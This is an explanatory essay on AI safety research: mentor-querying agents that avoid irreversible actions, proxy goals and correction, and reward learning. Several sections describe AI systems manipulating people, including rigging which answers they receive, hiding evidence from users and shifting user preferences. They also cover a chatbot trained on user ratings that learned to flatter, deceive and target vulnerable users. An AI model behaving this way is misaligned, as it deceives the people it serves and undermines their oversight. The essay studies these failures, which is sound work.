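If the household assistant buys the wrong tea, it can buy another brand next week, but later feedback can't restore a document it shredded by mistake. A system that learns by trial and error will eventually make an irreversible mistake like this. Some researchers have therefore designed systems that act alone only when they have good reason to think an action is safe, and otherwise let a person decide.

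*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why a machine needs outside help. The machine has two possible actions: one earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a permanent state where the reward is always 0, which Kosoy calls a trap. Without information about which action leads to the trap, every strategy fails in one of the two possible cases. A person often knows what to avoid, even if they couldn't write down the rule, so the machine can let them choose and observe what they do.

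The robot in the off-switch game deferred to the human only when it expected to gain by deferring, whereas here the designer builds in the rule for handing over control.

### Three hypotheses and a shredder

Suppose the assistant is clearing out its owner's old papers. It can file a paper or shred it, and only shredding is irreversible. It has three hypotheses about what the owner would do. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

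| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Old menus | Old bills | Old letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreds anything | 60% | Might shred | Might shred | Might shred |
| Keeps letters | 30% | Might shred | Might shred | Never shreds |
| Keeps letters and bills | 10% | Might shred | Never shreds | Never shreds |

A simplified version of Kosoy's procedure goes like this:

1. The assistant picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and finds the best action under it.
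2. It checks whether the owner might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list.
3. If so, it acts. If any hypothesis rules the action out, it hands the choice to the owner.
4. It updates the probabilities after watching the owner, and drops any hypothesis that falls below a threshold, here 1%.

The assistant shreds menus without asking, because all three hypotheses allow it. It has to ask before shredding the first bill, even though it is 90% sure that the owner shreds bills. The owner shreds the bill, which rules out "keeps letters and bills", so the assistant handles later bills without asking.

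The first time the assistant is about to shred a letter, it asks again, and the owner files the letter. An owner who shreds anything might still file half their letters, so this only halves the odds of "shreds anything" against "keeps letters", from 2:1 to 1:1. After the owner has filed eight letters, the odds are 1:128 and the assistant discards "shreds anything". It has asked nine questions and needs no more. A lower threshold for discarding a hypothesis would make the assistant less likely to discard the true one, but it would have to ask more questions.

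Kosoy proves that this kind of system loses very little on average, compared with the best possible strategy, if it plans far enough ahead. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, actions and hypotheses. It also assumes an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Such an advisor may be safe but aimless, so the system can do much better than the person it learned from.

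However, Kosoy's limit on the number of questions grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. Going from a hundred hypotheses to a million multiplies the limit by more than a million. All the hypotheses also share one known reward function, so they can differ on what shredding a letter leads to, but not on how bad that result would be.

### Pessimism about things that have never happened

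*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid disasters that nobody thought to list. The agent considers its most probable models of the world, taking just enough of them to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models and prefers the plan with the highest score. It asks a mentor for help when every plan scores zero or when it estimates that the mentor would do sufficiently better.

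Take an event that has never happened, such as the shredding of a passport. Alongside the true model of the world there is a twin that makes identical predictions until someone shreds a passport, and then predicts zero reward for ever. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can count against the twin without counting equally against the true model. As long as the agent keeps the twin in its set, shredding the passport scores zero, so the agent does something else or asks. Cohen and Hutter show that:

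chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − share of belief covered) / (starting probability of the twin)

If the twin starts with a probability of one in 10,000, the agent must cover 99.9999% of its belief to keep the risk below 1%.

The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. It still doesn't know what shredding a passport would lead to, because it never tries. It can stay uncertain about this for ever without asking, since it does other things instead. But Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. The true model has to be among the agent's candidates, and any set broad enough for us to safely assume this is far too large to compute with.

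### Copying a person where the models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses no rewards and has the system copy a person. Suppose the system has three plausible models of its owner, which give probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% that the owner would shred a certain paper and otherwise file it. The system takes the lowest probability for each action, so it shreds the paper 70% of the time, files it 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 20%. Its probability of shredding the paper without asking is therefore never higher than the owner's probability of shredding it under any plausible model.

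Cohen and colleagues prove that the cube of the probability of asking at each step, summed over infinitely many steps, is finite. The number of questions in t steps therefore grows no faster than t^(2/3).

They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The system began with about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions, or roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

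The theorems guarantee much less than this. With the settings used in the test, the proven limit on questions is far larger than the number of steps, so the system could ask at every step without reaching it. The limit on disasters is also weak. In a run of only 100 steps with two actions, the theorem limits the risk of a disaster only if the person's own chance of causing it is below about one in 10⁹⁰⁰. This assumes that the true model has a starting probability of one half and that the system considers any model with at least 5% of the weight of those ranked at or above it.

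### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, represent each situation as a list of numerical features. They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent never sees how close it came to a catastrophe and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Even with this assumption, they prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, catastrophe becomes almost certain in some cases. For example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, and an answer about one kind doesn't help with the others. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of them, and it gets half of those guesses wrong. If each wrong guess has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's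 chance of avoiding one over 450,000 wrong guesses is about one in 77,000, whereas a mentor who knew the right action each time would run no risk.

An agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of strategies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives more weight to strategies that have matched the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor for help occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering. The risk of catastrophe then approaches the mentor's own, and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help falls to zero.

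The table shows how fast the limits on the number of questions grow, ignoring constants and logarithms. For Kosoy's system, t is roughly how many steps ahead it plans.

| Design | Questions in t steps | Increase when t is 10,000 times larger | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | t^(1/4) | 10 times | How the world and the advisor behave; rewards are known |
| Cohen and Hutter | Falling rate, no formula | Not known | Which rewards follow which actions |
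| Cohen and colleagues | t^(2/3) | 460 times | What the person would do |
| Plaut and colleagues, one feature | t^(5/6) | 2,200 times | What the mentor would do |
| Plaut and colleagues, ten features | t^(41/42) | 8,000 times | What the mentor would do |

With ten features, the agent asks for help almost as often in a long run as in a short one. Making the run 10,000 times longer lowers the limit on its extra risk by only about a third.

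None of these guarantees requires eliminating uncertainty about human values. Kosoy's system starts with no such uncertainty, and the systems that copy a person never represent values. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that knowing exactly what someone would do is not enough to determine their reward function.

The first algorithm from Plaut and colleagues only avoids catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards when actions have lasting effects. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking both fall to zero. Kosoy had assumed a finite number of situations, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one. The 2025 result allows infinitely many, but guarantees only that the agent matches the mentor.

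### When the answers run out or come slowly

Suppose the owner of the shredding assistant will answer only three questions. The assistant uses one on a bill and two on letters, and the owner files both letters. "Shreds anything" still has a probability of one third. After that, the assistant can file every letter, which may leave the owner with a houseful of unwanted paper, or it can act on its best guess and perhaps destroy something the owner would have kept. The assistant can easily wait by filing letters, but a self-driving car in fast traffic may have no safe way to wait.

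A cap also breaks the rule that kept the imitator cautious. In the earlier example, it shredded 70% of the time, filed 10% and asked 20%. If it can no longer ask and scales up the other two figures to total 100%, it shreds 87.5% of the time, more often than two of its three models predict.

The impossibility result from Plaut and colleagues covers every fixed cap on questions, because a fixed number is eventually tiny compared with the number of steps. But a cap may do no harm over a limited period. Part of Kosoy's bound on the chance of needing more than K questions halves whenever K doubles, so a designer who knows how long the system will run could choose a cap that it probably won't reach.

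When the channel is slow, the system can keep its guarantee by waiting for answers. Suppose it asks exactly t^(2/3) questions in t actions, and each answer takes as long as 100 actions.

| Actions | Questions | Total time compared with never waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 times as long |
| 1 million | 10,000 | Twice as long |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1.1 times as long |

The slow answers mostly delay the early work, because the delay per action shrinks as questions become rarer. With a cap of 5,000 questions, the same system would run out of questions after about 354,000 actions.

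Asking for help works only if the system waits for the answer. In all of these models, help arrives before the action takes effect. A system that acts while its question is pending loses the guarantee, even if the answer is excellent.

### Acting no faster than people can correct the goal

A person can also let the system act freely and correct its goal from time to time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this works. In its model, everything the person cares about competes for limited resources, but the robot pursues a proxy goal that includes only some of those things.

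One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while engagement and diversity take more work. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The starting scores below are invented, and no score can fall below zero.

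| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.4 | 3.0 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first, because revenue and engagement were low. It then keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until neither is left, and the proxy improves throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the neglected qualities can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Their main condition is roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable.

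Updating the proxy can prevent this. At each check, the designers name the qualities where an improvement would currently matter most. In the example, they would switch to diversity and well-being once those had fallen below 5. The switch comes in time if:

speed of change × time between updates ≤ distance the robot can safely move

The robot can raise revenue and engagement by 3.4 points each before the total drops below where it started. With weekly checks, it must therefore raise each by less than 3.4 points a week, and with checks every four weeks, by less than 0.85 points a week. If people can't give feedback often enough for the robot's speed, the robot has to slow down.

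The time between updates has to include the time people take to notice a problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call community well-being extremely hard to measure, so a weekly meeting might not catch its decline for months. Each update is also a complete, new goal based on the current state of the world, which takes far more information than a yes-or-no answer. The robot also must not waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

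Another remedy is to make the robot leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the model, combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many things nobody has told it about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with other work on limiting how strongly a system optimises.

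A nearly correct proxy may also need correcting. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is right except that it gives a small reward to a state that is only a step towards the goal. The system scores best by staying in that state for ever, like someone who saves for a holiday and never takes it. An update could still fix this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can likewise rebuild diversity when told to, but the correction would come too late if the users of a real website had left for good.

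### Testing the helper and the list

Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. Such mentors may be more common than one would guess from the Claude Code testers who approved a dangerous command. Those testers were judging a command that someone else had written, whereas the designs in this section ask the person what they would do themselves, and few of the testers would have typed that command. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to take those actions by chance. Asking for a demonstration is therefore safer than asking for approval, although it takes more of the person's time.

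Kosoy's rule works badly when people make mistakes, though. Suppose the owner keeps letters but shreds one by accident. The true hypothesis gave this zero probability, so the assistant drops it and starts shredding letters without asking. The designer could allow for accidents by having both hypotheses in which the owner keeps letters include a 1% chance of shredding one. But the rule treats an action as safe if the owner might take it under every hypothesis, so the assistant would then shred letters from the start. The designer would have to set a minimum probability for "might", and the proof doesn't cover that version.

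The assistant can also fail to ask for help when the designer has left the true hypothesis off the list. Suppose the owner normally shreds old bills but needs the ones from 2019 for a legal dispute, and no hypothesis mentions this. Once the assistant has ruled out "keeps letters and bills", the other two hypotheses agree that bills can go in the shredder, so it shreds the evidence without asking. Cohen and colleagues accept that in many settings the true model won't be on the list. They consider it plausible that if the closest model on the list rarely causes a certain disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they haven't proved this.

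Asking about unfamiliar situations offers some protection, because the assistant can notice that a paper is unusual without a hypothesis about legal disputes. But its measure of similarity must reflect what makes the paper important. If the assistant has seen its owner shred a bill from 2018, it may treat a similar-looking bill from 2019 as familiar and shred it without asking.

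## Systems that can influence the answers they receive

The owner of the shredding assistant would have chosen to file the letter no matter how the assistant asked. Many answers are less stable. People reply differently when they are tired or when a question is worded to favour one answer, and another member of the household might say something else. An assistant that chooses whom to ask, when, and in what words therefore has some control over what it learns, and it may be able to predict which choice will make its job easier.

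### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the reply as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child scores 10 if it ends up with the banker's reward function and 1 if it ends up with the doctor's. Whether the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what it expects each to say.

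| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

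In the last row, the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, so it isn't really learning. It asks its mother and scores 10. A learning process is riggable if the system's actions can change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with.

A riggable process can make a system act against every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. The child still asks her, even though this is worse under either function, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable process never makes such a choice when it acts optimally, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

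A process is uninfluenceable if the answers are evidence about something that the system's actions can't change. In the first row, the answers are evidence about whether the child belongs to a banking family or a medical one. The process in the second row fails this stricter test. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that the right career is whichever one the parent they ask names, even though no fact about the world could make both conclusions correct.

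A process can be unriggable and still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that whichever side it plays, it wants the other to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

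Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error on a small grid. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked nobody kept assigning equal probability to the two careers. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct and compared each agent with one that always pursued the career the mother would name.

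| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Score it expected | Its true score | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

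The first agent wasted moves asking a question whose answer was certain, because its goal would change only when it heard the answer. The second agent avoided the question for the same reason.

### Cake or death

The idea goes back to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which describes an agent that gives equal probability to two views of morality. The agent scores one point for each cake it bakes if the first view is right, or one point for each death it causes if the second is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first which view is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

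One mistake is to have the agent judge its future actions by its present values. If people answered "cake", it would bake a cake, which is worth only 0.5 to an agent that is still undecided. If they answered "death", it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing three deaths without asking, so the agent doesn't ask. An agent that judges each action by the values it will hold at the time expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, so it asks.

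That correction isn't enough if the agent has worked out that people will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while three deaths are still worth 1.5 if the agent stays undecided, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have given something up to get the answer. The fault is that the agent already knows what people will say but doesn't update its values until they say it.

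### Why a question about a fixed fact can't be rigged

Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't have this fault. For any claim and any yes-or-no question:

P(yes) × P(claim, given yes) + P(no) × P(claim, given no) = P(claim)

The average of the possible posteriors therefore always equals the prior. A system can expect an answer to change its beliefs, but not in any particular direction on average.

The household assistant began with even odds on whether its owner values an hour at £10 or £30. If it words its question to make delivery sound attractive, a £30 owner says "delivery" 95% of the time and a £10 owner says it 90% of the time. (The household numbers in this section are invented.) The table compares an assistant that allows for the wording with one that still assumes that either owner gives the fitting answer 80% of the time.

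| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Belief in £30, allowing for the wording | Belief in £30, assuming 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivery" | 92.5% | 51% | 80% |
| "Shop" | 7.5% | 33% | 20% |
| Average | | 50% | 75.5% |

Wording a question to influence the answer only makes the answer less informative to an assistant that accounts for the wording. An assistant that doesn't account for it can use the wording to raise its own belief from 50% to an average of 75.5%. To do this on purpose, it must be able to predict the wording's effect in one part of its design and ignore that effect in the part that learns values.

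The guarantee holds only under the assistant's own probabilities. If the owner is more suggestible than the assistant believes, an outside observer may be able to predict which way the assistant's beliefs will drift. The assistant can't plan to exploit an effect it doesn't know about, but its beliefs can still end up wrong.

The guarantee also requires the owner's answer to be evidence about a fact that the answer doesn't determine. If a designer instead programs the assistant to treat whatever its owner approves as right, the assistant has a reason to get a "yes" by any available means.

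Armstrong proposed that value learners should obey the same rule as Bayesian beliefs, which is that the expected future estimate must equal the current one. He called this "conservation of expected ethics" and required it to hold given any fact, not just overall. Suppose the agent will soon discover whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and someone reliable is about to tell it that the harder option is the moral one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the overall average doesn't change, but the agent would still rather not be told, because the answer will always favor the harder option. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and that the condition may be too strong.

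A second proposal is to compensate the agent for any change in its values, so that it expects to score the same whether or not the change happens. It then has no reason to block the change or encourage it. However, it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and it might not protect the mechanism that updates its values.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third remedy, in which the system aims for the answer it would have received if it had not interfered. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal someone would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so. The comparison agent in the grid test works this way. However, the designers must decide in advance what counts as asking, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people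 can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### When each answer counts for more

A limited channel can give an assistant more to gain from biasing an answer. Suppose the assistant follows the majority of its owner's answers, which are each right 80% of the time, and can bias exactly one. If there is only one answer, the biased answer always decides the result. Otherwise, it decides the result only if the others are tied. With three answers, the other two are tied 32% of the time, and with 21, the other 20 are tied 0.2% of the time.

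More answers don't help if the leading wording biases all of them in the same way. An assistant that uses this wording 21 times will typically get the answer "delivery" 19 times from an owner whose hour is worth only £10. If it still assumes the answers are 80% accurate, it will end up with odds of more than ten billion to one that the hour is worth £30.

Later honest answers can outweigh a biased one, unless the query budget has run out. A small budget also makes it harder to notice a system that avoids certain questions. An assistant that can ask ten questions for a thousand decisions can't ask about most of them, so its owner can't easily tell whether it skipped a question to save its budget or to avoid the answer.

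Short questions with fixed wording leave less room for persuasion, since a designer who fixes the wording rules out leading questions. But a narrow channel doesn't make a riggable process safe, as the parent example shows. The child chooses which of two people to ask and hears a one-word answer, and this is enough to determine its reward function completely. Experiments would have to measure how much manipulation a shorter question prevents.

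### Hiding evidence from the person who answers

A system can also influence answers by controlling what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant would ever do this if it shared the human's goals exactly. The paper defines interference as an action that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effects on the world.

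In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains her 1 if the installation worked and loses her 2 if it failed. Without a log, she can't tell whether it worked, so running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average and she doesn't run it. The best assistant turns logging on, so that she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises her average gain from 0 to 0.5. An assistant trained to get good ratings might leave logging off, because an error message can lower its rating.

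Emmons and colleagues also found three situations in which interference helps the human. In the first, she wants to install one of ten versions of a program. She can see which versions are available, but only the assistant can see which will work with her other software. If it can't tell her, the best it can do is hide the incompatible ones. If she knows that it does this, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

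In the second situation, a human picks between two computers that differ in a way she hardly cares about. The assistant needs to know her opinion on a more important difference, so it makes one computer look like a different type and watches what she picks. It can then make later decisions for her without asking each time. A person might reasonably object to this deception even if it served her goals.

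In the third, hiding details reduces mistakes. One of two settings is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the better setting's expected value is 4. If the human chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, she scores 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, she makes more mistakes when the value is 1 and fewer when it is 7, and the extra mistakes lower her average more than the avoided ones raise it.

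Emmons and colleagues proved that a limited channel makes a difference here. If the assistant can send unlimited messages that take no time or effort and that the human understands, the pair can always do as well as possible without the first kind of interference. If the human can send such messages too, the pair doesn't need the false choice either. Real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text. An assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything from a human who plays optimally, however narrow the channel.

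The theorems compare an unlimited channel with no channel, so they don't show that every extra bit reduces interference. In the off-switch games of Garber and colleagues, making one more message available sometimes made an AI defer less, so interference may not fall steadily as channel capacity grows.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But most users don't know the policy of the system they use. An owner who sees three energy tariffs can't tell whether the assistant removed the unsuitable ones or the ones that would have given it more work.

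### Changing what people want

An assistant could also change its owner's preferences and then report them accurately. Honest updating does not protect against this, because the owner really does have the new preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the first one −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total after three is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper also proves a more general result about preferences that can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead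 will cause the change.

Short-term planning doesn't always prevent this. A recommender that plans only for the next click may serve clickbait and damage its users' trust, whereas one that plans further ahead would predict that loss.

Another option is to learn what Bob wants at the start and keep to it. This works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing them, the system will keep him believing and talk him out of any doubts. Pursuing a goal fixed at the start can also change what a person wants. In an example based on the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him, but he hates being a poet once he becomes one.

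The paper compares eight possible goals for such a system, all of which have flaws. The most cautious goal allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, the only option this allows is doing nothing.

A designer with a small query budget may spend it all at the start and then optimise the result, which is the policy that can keep Bob a believer. A slow channel creates an incentive to make the user more predictable. In the earlier household assistant example, natural change in 100 preferences produced 8.1 bits of new uncertainty a week, and the owner supplied only 5 bits. If the assistant could steer the owner into firmer habits, so that each preference flipped half as often, the new uncertainty would fall to about 4.5 bits a week, and the channel could then be enough. This is an inference from the entropy-rate condition,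 and no one has observed it in a real system.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. When preferences aren't directly observable, it suggests comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe the same owner living without the assistant. Checking for change also uses up answers the assistant could have learned from.

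### Questions that do damage

Kosoy has posed an open problem in which asking a question can itself be disastrous, whereas the worst result so far has been a misleading answer. An agent doesn't know which of several sets of beliefs its user holds. In each round it either takes a final action, which earns a reward, or asks the user a question with an annotation attached. The question may produce a useful number, produce nothing, or end the game with a reward of zero. The same question can be safe with one annotation and ruinous with another, and the agent doesn't know in advance which annotations are safe. The challenge is to find conditions under which some method earns nearly the best possible reward with few questions.

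A question can do harm by revealing a secret, distressing the assistant's owner, or presenting an argument that changes what the owner believes. To tell whether a question is safe, the assistant needs to know something about its owner, which it may only be able to learn by asking.

Suppose acting now is worth 0.6 and acting after a useful answer is worth 0.9. If asking has probability p of causing a disaster worth 0, its expected value is 0.9 × (1 − p), so the assistant should ask only if p is below one third. Identifying one reward function among a million takes 20 error-free answers, and if each question has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is 18%. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, the assistant needs at least 38 answers, and the total risk rises to 32%.

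A tight query budget reduces this danger by limiting the number of chances for disaster. A slow channel doesn't limit that number, but it gives people time to check each question before the assistant asks it. The most dangerous channel has noisy answers and no limit on questions, since the assistant has to keep asking to make up for the noise. These conclusions follow from simple probability and assume that the risks are independent. A rule against long arguments would presumably lower the risk per question, but it might also remove the explanation that made a question safe.

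### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to influence the users who rated it (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In some scenarios the users liked to hear their harmful wishes endorsed, and in others they couldn't see that the chatbot had failed at a task. The chatbot was almost entirely well behaved at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to flatter users, mislead them and encourage harmful choices.

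When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding safety training did little to stop the manipulation but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experimenters designed the users to be exploitable, so the results show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people.

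The newer evidence mostly concerns sycophancy, which is milder than targeted manipulation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and present in every version after it. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. But post-training includes learning from written examples as well as from preferences, so these results don't show that human ratings are the cause.

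Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training, which also doesn't use ratings, increased wrong answers, and increased them more when the user had stated a belief. *Position* (2026) argues that labels that reward affirmation predictably produce sycophancy, and cites updates that OpenAI withdrew because they were too flattering. This is consistent with the 2024 experiment, but it doesn't test whether a deployed model picks out vulnerable users.

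A thumbs-up carries at most one bit, but the chatbot may have written several pages before receiving it. Limiting what users can say in reply therefore doesn't limit how much the chatbot can say to persuade them. Limiting the number of ratings might help, because a system that learns only by trial and error could have too few examples to discover whom it can manipulate. If 2% of users are vulnerable, ten ratings have an 82% chance of including none from vulnerable users, and a hundred ratings have a 13% chance. The experiment didn't test such small numbers, since its therapy scenarios alone drew on 76,800 opening situations. A model that had already learned from other text how to recognise gullible people would need fewer ratings to start targeting them.
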